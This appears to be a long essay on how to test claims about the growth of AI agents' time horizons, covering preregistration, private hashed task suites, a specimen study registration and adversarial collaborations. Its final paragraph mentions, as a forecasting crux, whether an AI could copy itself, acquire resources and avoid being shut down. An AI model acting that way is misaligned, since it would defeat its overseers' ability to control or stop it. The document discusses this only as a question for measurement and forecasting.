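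The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging to Naam's numbers. Some of the work that researchers delegate cannot succeed, for example because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. If this is true of 15% of tasks at every length, a model must succeed on 94% of the feasible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Removing the impossible tasks from OpenAI's two figures would then raise its 80% horizon from 12 minutes to about 50, and the ratio of 33 would fall to 8. The 50% horizon would rise much less, from a little over two hours to a little over three. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 80% of them all.

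The gap in level remains despite these objections, and METR expected such a gap. The evidence about growth is weaker. At METR's recent pace, the horizon should slightly more than double in four months. On a curve as shallow as OpenAI's, that would raise success on two-to-four-hour tasks only from 46% to about 57%, and a modest shift towards harder tasks could cancel out that rise. OpenAI could rule this out by rerunning its June tasks on its October model.

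### Open-ended tasks that need judgment

OpenAI's models also do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier to do and to check. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. METR's November 2026 update addressed the question by adding tasks without a clear right answer.

In one test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Yet METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar must therefore be lower than what the researchers would consider useful. A replicator who recorded only whether each design was useful would have scored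 every model at zero and concluded that nothing had improved.

METR had noticed the same unevenness earlier in the year. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September, METR was regularly using two tests of this kind (METR, 2026). Sunlight asks an agent to carry out open-ended research and write a report, and *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* tests conceptual reasoning. METR's November summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) reports a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget. METR writes these summaries, but Anthropic could review and edit the September and November ones before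 METR signed off.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told *MIT Technology Review* that the shortfall on open-ended tasks was no surprise. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think that the gap between checkable and open-ended work is widening. Whether they are right depends partly on what "widening" means. If both kinds of work have a time horizon, the ratio between them after *d* months is

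$$\text{ratio}(d) = \text{ratio}(0) \cdot 2^{\,d\left(\frac{1}{\tau_c} - \frac{1}{\tau_o}\right)}$$

where *τ_c* is the doubling time for checkable work and *τ_o* the one for open-ended work. If these are equal, the ratio stays constant, but the difference in hours still doubles along with the horizons. An optimist and a pessimist could look at the same data and each claim to be right. With doubling times of four and eight months, the ratio itself doubles every eight months, and the gap is widening in a sense that matters for forecasts.

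METR's published results can't yet show which is happening. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is an improvement, but it can't be converted into hours of programming. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In a September note, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. If so, testing whether the trend holds in real work becomes harder, because a study that samples only tasks would miss what is left to people. Narayanan also reports that AI agents have shown weak creativity and judgment in open-ended research, but accepts that they might soon overcome this.

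### A random sample of real work

A better test would take its tasks from people's working days. At random moments during the week, a program would prompt each participant to record what they are about to do next. This would catch activities that nobody would write down as a task, such as deciding which of two experiments to run. Asking about work under way would pick too many long tasks, because a random moment is 16 times as likely to fall within a four-hour task as within a 15-minute one. Some answers will be meetings or other work that a model cannot attempt, and the replicator should report how much of the week such work takes up.

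For everything else, the participant writes a short brief and the replicator saves a copy of the relevant files. The participant then does the work as usual, while an equally skilled outsider and several AI models attempt it using only the brief and files. The models get a generous computing budget that both sides have agreed on. The outsider is included because METR's horizons also refer to people new to a project. If the outsider and the models fail where the participant succeeds, they probably lacked context. If the participant fails too, the task may have been impossible.

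The people who would normally use the result should grade it without knowing who produced it. Models and people tend to write differently, so an assistant can first put all the results into the same format. Graders should also guess the source of each result, and if they guess right much more often than chance, the grading was not really blind. They could estimate how many hours of further work each result needs instead of passing or failing it. The replicator can still set a pass mark in advance, but the estimates will also show when a model improves from useless to nearly usable.

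To measure growth, the replicator should test models whose release dates span at least a year on the same tasks, with the same graders, at about the same time. Any change in what people delegate then affects every model equally. Companies whose models are being tested should not supply the tasks, since they could train on similar work.

With 300 tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from five minutes to 40 hours, and a success curve as shallow as OpenAI's, the 50% horizon would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. The number of doublings between two models a year apart would be accurate to within about 0.9. That is enough to distinguish a doubling time of 3.6 months (3.3 doublings a year) from one of 12 months (one doubling a year). Disagreement among graders would widen both margins. The average task would take 6.5 hours, so paying the outsiders $100 an hour would cost about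 $200,000, before grading and computing.

Each side should forecast both the 50% horizon and its doubling time. A defender of the trend might predict a horizon at least a fifth as long as METR's for the same model, and a doubling time below six months. Someone who agrees with Naam might predict a horizon at most a tenth as long, and a doubling time above ten months. Each side could be right about one number, but the doubling time matters more for long-range forecasts. Starting from Naam's 12 minutes at 80% success, the horizon would reach one working month in about three years if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in nearly ten years if it doubles every 12.

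## Registering the predictions and the analysis in advance

Forecasts like these can settle an argument only if nobody can adjust them, or the analysis, after the results are known. An analyst of time-horizon data has to choose a starting year (2019, 2023 or 2024), a version of METR's suite, a 50% or an 80% horizon, and one of at least two curves, and decide whether to keep the public tasks and whether to count failed human attempts. With three starting years and two options for each of the other five choices, the same data allow 96 defensible analyses. Preregistration commits the researchers to one analysis, or to a stated set, before the results exist.

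### Why cheap experiments need a registered plan

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how far such choices can move a result. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. There were 2,430 versions of the experiment, combining nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring, and people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores across the versions ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that they do the reverse.

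Some of this spread may be real, since models can differ in how they respond to anchors. A typical paper would also average over several questions, which narrows the range. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative, but it also shows how a researcher could produce a false robustness check by picking three models from different companies that happen to agree and presenting them as independent confirmation.

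Vaccaro is concerned about experiments that are both cheap and flexible, where running another version takes seconds and costs pennies. Experiments on people are flexible, but recruiting participants for every variation is expensive. Ordinary AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring leave fewer choices. Running an AI agent on day-long tasks costs far more than pennies, but reanalysing the results costs almost nothing. ErnestScribbler, for example, had an AI write practically all of the code for the reanalysis of METR's data.

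Vaccaro quotes an objection to preregistration from the economist John Horton and colleagues. If an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be", since doubters can run it again. Vaccaro replies that cheap reruns let a researcher search for a pleasing result, and that published code shows only the version the researcher settled on. Horton's objection is somewhat persuasive for METR's past results, which several outsiders have reanalysed from the public data. It is much less persuasive for a test on private tasks, which readers cannot rerun.

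### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro's template begins with the exact test conditions: each model's full version name, its settings, the limits on computing and retries, the date of access and the complete text of every prompt. Researchers running a time-horizon study would also record the agent software, which lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

The researchers then disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but readers should know about it, because the researchers may have kept the one that gave the expected answer. Similarly, a team that developed its agent software mainly on one company's models may have lengthened the time horizons it measures for that company's models.

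The template separates confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for new hypotheses. For each confirmatory analysis, researchers specify in advance the main outcome, the statistical test, how they will interpret the result, and how they will handle refusals and garbled answers. If a model grades the answers, they also specify its version and instructions. Researchers can still run exploratory analyses as long as they label them as exploratory.

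Researchers checking robustness list every variation beforehand and report them all. Results from three models are much stronger evidence if the researchers tested only those three than if they tested six and reported the three that worked. A replicator could register all 96 analyses of the time horizon this way, along with a rule for combining them, such as taking the median doubling time.

Staged plans suit capability trends especially well. Vaccaro gives the example of a rule that researchers will switch to harder questions from a backup set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. The switch is allowed because they set the rule in advance.

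Finally, researchers say which data and code they will share, and attest that they have not begun collecting data. In most AI experiments nobody can check that attestation, because the researchers could have run everything before registering. This is less of a problem for a study of future models, because only a model's developer and people with early access can test it before release. The registration should therefore say whether anyone on the team has had such access.

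### Registered reports and their record

Peer reviewers assess a registered report twice. Before the data exist, they judge the question and the methods, and the journal decides whether to accept the study. After the study, they check that the researchers followed the plan and that the results support the conclusions, but they cannot reject the paper for having dull results. This matters especially for replications. The early editorial *Registered Reports* says that scientists have few incentives to conduct replications or report negative results.

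The registered report format seems to make a large difference. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could explain the gap. However, researchers chose the format themselves and may choose it more often for hypotheses they doubt, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

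Preregistration without review has a weaker record. Researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but there was no clear difference in the share of positive results or the size of effects. A likely explanation is that nobody checks an unreviewed plan, so it can be too vague to constrain anything. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Some earlier comparisons that found a difference had counted registered reports among the preregistered studies.

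Review takes time, though, and delay is a bigger problem for studies of capability trends than for most psychology studies. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon more than triples during a six-month review, so a suite that was suitable at submission may be too easy by the time testing starts. A practical compromise is to have a few reviewers, including at least one known critic and one known defender, comment within a month, then register the revised plan publicly.

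### Preregistration in machine learning

Medical researchers have registered clinical trials for decades, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov holds over half a million studies. Machine-learning researchers started much later. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 whose reviewers judged proposals before the researchers ran the experiments. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) recommended registered reports to the field, partly because early feedback could keep researchers from spending large sums on computing for a flawed design.

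*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-part form. Researchers fill in the question, outcome, data and measure of success before they train a model, and the details of the finished model before they test it. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. When Hofman and colleagues predicted how widely social media posts would spread, they reached accuracies close to 100% on whether a post would get at least ten reposts, but explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts.

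Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey data. Several had to be reminded to commit to one option. Asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three described steps that reused the test data, which the form is meant to prevent. Evidently, someone also needs to check the form.

More recent guidance covers AI evaluations directly. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase and explain any departures from it at the end of the sixth. The accompanying paper, *PREP-Eval*, points to the incentives of AI companies, whose reports on new models give little information about why they chose particular benchmarks or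 whether they ran others. The plan is "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", and evaluators may adjust the analysis after a first look at the data. That flexibility is reasonable for a company choosing a customer-service bot, but two sides in a dispute should not allow it for their main result.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks that compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three groups of voluntary practices, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, built on the draft in July. In *Automated Evaluation of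 Large Language Models* (2026), it tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start. But the document doesn't cover AI agents or the interpretation of results, which are both central to the time-horizon dispute.

Few people follow this advice so far. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting evaluations that includes a field for preregistration. That field was empty for all 635 benchmarks examined.

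Replication itself has gained more recognition. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018, is an official track at the December 2026 conference. Failures to reproduce a result are as welcome as confirmations. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a journal accept each paper first, but it does not require a registered plan. Reviewers therefore see the results before they decide, as they do for ordinary papers.

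### Planning for models that do not exist

Replicators cannot name future models in advance, so their plan has to state which ones will qualify. It is safer to choose models by release date and rank on an outside measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, than by release date alone or by whether they set a record on the replicators' own suite. Release date alone would let in many small models, and the trend is about leading ones. Including only record-setters would be worse, because some records are luck. If each measured horizon has an independent error of half a doubling, the best of two equally good models will look, on average, about 0.3 doublings better than it is, and the best of ten will look about 0.8 better. If the number of competing models grew from two to ten during the study, the trend would gain half a doubling from luck alone.

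The suite may also become too easy before the deadline. In April 2026, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports a study in which half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Older and smaller benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the questions private did not reliably prevent saturation.

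At the pace METR measured in November 2026, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would reach about 270 hours a year later. Measuring that would require tasks of several hundred hours, and paying one person $100 an hour to complete a 300-hour task costs $30,000. The 80% horizon is usually four to seven times shorter, so it would be about 40 to 70 hours. With 200 tasks lasting 1 to 160 hours and METR's average success curve, the standard error would be about 0.4 doublings for the later model's 80% horizon, compared with 0.8 for its 50% horizon.

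If models still become too capable for the suite to measure, the replicator needs an extension procedure that both sides accepted beforehand. The longer tasks should already exist, and the replicator must run every model in the comparison on them. A single factor would not work for converting old horizons to the new suite, because when METR changed its suite in January 2026, some models' horizons got longer and others got shorter.

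The tasks need to be private to avoid contamination. According to the *Digest*, OpenAI no longer considers SWE-bench Verified a reliable measure of leading models' coding ability, partly because the public benchmark is increasingly likely to be contaminated. But if the tasks are secret, critics need proof that nobody swapped them during the study. A cryptographic hash, which is a short string calculated from a file, provides that proof. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The replicator publishes the hashes at registration, and an auditor recalculates them from the tasks at the end to check that they match.

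Each task should have its own hash, so the team can publish one task without exposing the others. Adding a long random string to each file before hashing it stops outsiders from testing guesses about its contents. A hash doesn't prove that the tasks are good or that they stayed secret. It also doesn't stop a team from registering five suites and revealing only the most convenient one, so the team should declare every suite it has built. An independent organisation could hold the tasks instead. Defense One (2026) describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, though it will initially cover only image analysis.

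Elicitation is harder to fix in advance, because better agent software will appear during the study. When METR changed its software, the gap between GPT-4o's horizon and Claude Sonnet 4.5's widened from 13-fold to 27-fold, which would shorten the doubling time between their releases from 4.4 months to 3.5. Much of the widening may be due to chance, but a replicator who upgraded the software halfway through could mistake a similar effect for faster progress.

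The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends scoring all models identically but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators should record every change, the reason for it and its effect. To measure a trend, the team can plan to give every model the same amount of tuning on separate practice tasks, then rerun the old models with the newest software. Because companies withdraw models, the team should also run them at the start. Rerunning a downloadable model, which no company can withdraw, can show how much the software alone has changed the results.

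### A specimen registration

The plan below is for a hypothetical study registered on 15 January 2027. The study tests whether growth continues at its fast recent pace or slows to the earlier doubling time of seven months.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How fast does the time horizon of leading models grow from late 2026 to late 2027? |
| Predictions | Side A expects a doubling time of 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, or 3.3 doublings in a year. Side B expects seven months, or 1.7 doublings. |
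| Main outcome | The 80% time horizon, from the logistic curve of Kwa and colleagues. |
| Models | Three released in October to December 2026 (the reference models) and three released in the same months of 2027. They are the highest-ranked on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of the following January, with at most one per company. Any paying customer must be able to use them. |
| Tasks | 200 private software tasks, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one hour to 160 hours. The hashes are attached. |
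| Human times | Two people complete each task, under the attached rules for recruitment, pay and abandoned attempts. |
| Elicitation | Engineers spend two weeks tuning the agent software for each model on 30 practice tasks, then freeze it. Each attempt may cost up to 5% of what one person's work on the task costs. |
| Attempts | Two per task. The team repeats an attempt only if the testing software crashes. |
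| Reference runs | The reference models attempt the tasks in early 2027, and again in early 2028 with the newest software. The main analysis uses the later runs. If a company has withdrawn a model, the team adjusts its early run by the change in a downloadable model that it ran both times. |
| Main analysis | The team averages log₂ of the horizon in each group of three and converts the difference to doublings per 12 months. For the 95% interval, it redraws the sample of tasks 10,000 times and recalculates all six horizons each time. The hash of the code is attached. |
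| Reading the result | 2.8 doublings or more supports Side A, and 2.2 or fewer supports Side B. Anything between supports neither. |
| Saturation | If a model passes more than 80% of its attempts at tasks longer than 80 hours, the team records its horizon as "above 80 hours". If the reference horizon averages more than 11 hours, the team starts timing people on 15 longer reserve tasks by July 2027, and all six models attempt them. |
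| Faulty tasks | A reviewer who has not seen the models' results decides which tasks are faulty. The team drops them for every model. |
| Secondary analyses | The 50% horizon, an alternative curve, and tasks above and below 12 hours separately. The team reports all of them. |
| Earlier work | The team tried four agent programs on the practice tasks. No model has attempted the private tasks, and nobody on the team has had early access to any model. |
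| Changes to the plan | The team records each change in a dated public log, and publishes the result of the registered analysis in any case. |
| Deadline | Testing ends on 31 March 2028. The team publishes by 30 June 2028, whatever the result. |

If success falls with task length as it does on METR's suite, and repeated attempts at a task almost always have the same outcome, the estimated number of doublings would have a standard error of about 0.6. If one of the two predictions is correct, the study would then support it about 80% of the time and support the other about 3% of the time.

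The saturation rule's 11-hour threshold comes from Side A's prediction of 2.8 doublings, which would multiply a horizon by about seven. If the reference horizon is five hours, a final horizon above 80 hours means more than four doublings, so Side A wins even if the exact figure is unknown. If the reference horizon is 15 hours, the same result means only that there were more than 2.4 doublings, which doesn't settle the disagreement. The team has to decide in mid-2027 about the reserve tasks, because a 300-hour task takes a person about two months.

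Timing people on the 200 main tasks would cost about $1.25 million at $100 an hour, and running the models would cost up to $560,000. Timing people on the reserve tasks would add about $900,000. Writing the tasks may be the hardest part, since about 120 of the 200 would take people longer than eight hours, and METR's 1.1 suite had only 31 tasks that long.

### What registration cannot prevent

A registered study can still measure the wrong thing. Every task in this specimen has an automatic check, so the result would not address Scholl's objection that companies can train models on whatever they can check automatically. Registration might even make readers trust such a study too much, because they may take a carefully documented procedure as proof that the measure is valid.

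Researchers also depart from their plans, often without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* found that 24 of the 27 early preregistered studies it examined had at least one departure that the article did not fully disclose. Sample sizes, exclusions and statistical analyses changed most often. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the papers it checked had followed the plan or disclosed every change.

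Some departures from a registered plan improve a study. If METR had registered its analysis before finding the curve-fitting mistake it corrected in March 2026, the registered code would have contained the mistake, and following the plan exactly would have meant publishing time horizons that METR knew were too long. Publishing both the registered and the corrected results solves this problem, because readers can see how much the correction changed and which side it helped.

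Publishing the plan also lets AI companies adjust their releases and training to it. A company that wants its model in the specimen could hurry a release to meet the December deadline, or train specifically for long software tasks. The team can reduce the benefit of doing this by writing more tasks than it needs and holding a public lottery after the last eligible release to choose which ones count. The lottery would not help against training for long software tasks in general. If the specimen's models improved much faster than models did on hand-judged work from a random sample of people's working days, such training would be one possible reason.

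## Getting critics and defenders to design the test together

A registered plan binds only the people who wrote it. Suppose METR alone had written the specimen registration and growth had stayed fast. A critic could object that the tasks were too tidy, or that two people per task were too few, and METR could not show that the critic had ever thought otherwise. In an adversarial collaboration, critics and defenders design the test together, so the plan binds both sides. They may still argue about the result, but a critic who helped choose the method cannot easily reject that method afterwards.

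Researchers used adversarial collaboration before it had that name. In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about whether it matters that people take part in setting their own goals, published experiments they had jointly designed with Edwin Locke's help. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented the method as new in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Locke then told them about the earlier work, and they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001).

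### How the two sides work together

Daniel Kahneman wrote the first version of the rules, and Mellers and colleagues revised them after a trial. Their rules leave out a useful first step, in which each side restates the other's view until the other accepts the summary. In the dispute about METR's baselines, someone from METR might write that Witkin thinks experts save proportionally more time on long tasks. Witkin might answer that the real complaint is noise. Both would then know, before spending any money, that a study of experts' times would not settle their argument.

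Next they choose an arbiter, a colleague both sides trust, to coordinate the work, settle disagreements about the design, and collect and control the data. If one side withdraws, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened, so neither side can suppress an unwelcome result by quitting.

The participants then agree on a first study whose results could count against either side's view. If they disagree about unpublished data, the study includes a replication that both accept. For METR's trend, the replication could involve timing new people on the long private tasks whose completion times METR only estimated.

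Before the study starts, each side names results that would change its mind at least slightly and says how it would interpret an unexpected result. The arbiter records these statements because people later misremember them. An ordinary registration fixes what the analysts will do with the data, but not what a critic will conclude. Witkin could write, for example, "If experts save no more on long tasks than on short ones, I will accept the seven-month doubling time but still doubt the recent one."

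Under the rules, both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment after seeing the results. They work to deadlines because delays cause conflict. They publish one article with everyone as an author. The arbiter writes the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions. If the two sides still disagree, each adds a discussion of limited length.

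The trial behind these rules concerned a well-known puzzle in which people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were comparing Linda with a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought that the error disappears when people estimate frequencies, and that where it had persisted, people had misunderstood the word "and". For example, "friends and colleagues" usually means people who are either. Hertwig proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that it would eliminate the error, while Kahneman predicted that the error would remain.

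Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, gave each phrase to a different group of students and asked how many of 100 people like Linda it would fit. Some versions also asked about unrelated categories, such as high school teachers. The table gives the average answers.

| Phrase | One unrelated category | None | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| With "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
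| With "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favoured Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed leaving out the unrelated category, and the error disappeared with the wording "and are", as he had predicted. Kahneman then proposed adding five unrelated categories, and the error came back. Nobody had expected these categories to matter so much. Both men conceded something, but Kahneman considered the theory about "and" refuted, while Hertwig thought it was too early to say so.

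Mellers and colleagues reasonably argue that a collaboration can succeed without agreement if it produces surprising results and new hypotheses. But each side's extra experiment had produced the result that side wanted, which left outsiders without a verdict. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), who were outside the dispute, gave a clearer one in a later replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They again found the error with Linda but not with a second character, James, and they found no support for the theory about "and". FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

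### Income and happiness

Kahneman's best-known adversarial collaboration did end in agreement. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt sad. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness keeps rising well beyond that income. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, usually three times a day, and collected 1.7 million ratings on a continuous scale.

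In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) started by agreeing that Killingsworth's measure was the better one and that the plateau Kahneman and Deaton had found was real, so it should appear somewhere in Killingsworth's data. They guessed that the plateau applied only to an unhappy minority. After adjusting the old threshold for inflation, they split the data at $100,000 and compared people at the same happiness percentile within each income group.

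Among people at the 15th percentile of happiness, happiness rose less than a fifth as fast with income above $100,000 as below it. At the 30th percentile, it rose about nine-tenths as fast. At the 85th, it rose faster above $100,000, which nobody had expected. Kahneman and Deaton's earlier survey did not detect this because its questions were too easy to answer positively. People with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, so the survey in effect measured unhappiness and could not distinguish the happy from the very happy.

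The result satisfied the two sides but not other researchers. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the threshold was taken from the 2010 study rather than estimated from the new data. The analysis also allowed for a jump in happiness at $100,000 and found one among the unhappiest people, which the collaboration's article doesn't mention. When Arslan let the data determine the shape, a curve was not clearly better than a straight line. Bennedsen (2024), in a paper also titled *Income and emotional well-being*, found evidence of a plateau at around $200,000. Deaton took no part in the collaboration, and its article warns readers not to assume that he endorses it.

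Two adversaries can make the same mistake, and once they agree, neither has much reason to look for it. Suppose METR and a critic reanalysed old results together and concluded that growth is fast on tidy tasks and slow on messy ones. This conclusion would appeal to both because it would make each of them partly right. They should still test it on tasks that neither had seen when they reached it.

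### Two theories of consciousness

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a far stricter test. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers, the Cogitate consortium, agreed on three predictions and on what would count as passing or failing.

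The predictions concerned what happens while someone looks at a picture for between half a second and one and a half seconds:

| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what the person sees | The prefrontal cortex must carry this information | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex |
| How long the activity lasts | Short bursts when the picture appears and when it vanishes | As long as the picture is visible |
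| Which areas synchronise | Visual areas with the prefrontal cortex | Areas at the back with each other, throughout |

Neutral teams tested 256 people: 120 with functional magnetic resonance imaging, 102 with magnetoencephalography (which measures the brain's magnetic fields) and 34 with electrodes inside the skull. At least two laboratories used each method. The teams tuned their analysis on a third of the participants and ran the final tests on the rest.

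Some of each theory's predictions held, but important ones failed. The prefrontal cortex mostly showed no burst of activity when the picture vanished. Its activity indicated whether a person was looking at a face or an object, but mostly not which way the face was turned. Activity at the back of the brain did last as long as the picture, but without the lasting synchrony that integrated information theory predicted.

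The dispute continued. Supporters of integrated information theory said that only 12 electrodes had covered the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. The consortium declined to name a winner. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate as acrimonious at times, with a low point in 2023. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out plans for further tests in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include prominent supporters of both theories.

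Subject matter probably explains much of why the two outcomes differed. The two findings about income could both be true, of different people, and the adversaries had agreed which measure was better. The theories of consciousness each have a mathematical or computational core that nobody can yet test directly. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where in the brain the theories apply, and acknowledged that theorists could revise those claims and keep the core. Killingsworth and Kahneman also had an easier task, because they were looking for an explanation both could accept and had not registered any predictions that could fail. Although it ended less happily, the consciousness study tested its predictions much better.

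The argument about METR's baselines resembles the one about income because it concerns a measurable quantity, and METR could be right about the long trend while Witkin is right about the longest tasks. The argument about whether the trend holds in real work could end like the consciousness study, since a critic whose prediction fails on one sample of work can say that the real obstacle is elsewhere. Before the study, each participant should therefore say which parts of their view depend on the prediction and which they would keep if it failed.

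Another precaution is to show that the test can detect improvement where it exists. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that poor equipment can't explain the missing burst in the prefrontal cortex, because the same electrode sites responded strongly when the picture appeared. The sparse electrode coverage of early visual areas, however, left room to blame the equipment. A study of hand-judged work could include some automatically checkable tasks on which models are known to have improved. If the study detected that improvement but found none in the hand-judged work, a defender could not plausibly blame an insensitive test.

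### Forecasters on AI risk

Researchers have also used adversarial collaboration to study disagreements about the future of AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an irrecoverable collapse. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and the other eleven were concerned about the risk and had expertise in AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

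The institute paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes". These were questions, most of them due to be resolved by 2030, whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The project produced about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four.

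The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk, not because of anything the sceptics had said. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

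To rank the questions, the institute measured how much each answer should change a person's forecast on average. Forecasting Research Institute staff give these figures as an example of a fairly good question:

| | Forecast now | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

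The forecasts after "yes" and "no", weighted by their chances, average out to the present forecast. For the concerned participant, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Nobody can expect in advance to move in a particular direction, but they can expect to become less uncertain. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Entropy is zero for a certain outcome and highest at 50%. If *q* is the chance of "yes", the share of the uncertainty that the answer should remove is

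$$\text{value} = 1 - \frac{q\,H(p_{\text{yes}}) + (1-q)\,H(p_{\text{no}})}{H(p)}$$

This gives about 5% for the concerned participant and 9% for the sceptic, which matches the institute's description of such a question as 5 to 10% as informative as an oracle who reveals the final answer. The project's published data, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, also includes a question that had zero value for a sceptic called Eve, whose forecast was 3% and would have stayed at 3% after a wave of deadly and expensive cyberattacks.

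A question can be valuable to both people without bringing their views closer. If the two people in the table were answering the same question, "yes" would cut the gap between them from 24 points to about 3, but "no", which both think four times as likely, would widen it to about 29, so the expected gap would stay at about 24. The institute therefore used a second measure, the expected change in the gap. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It would narrow the gap for the median pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

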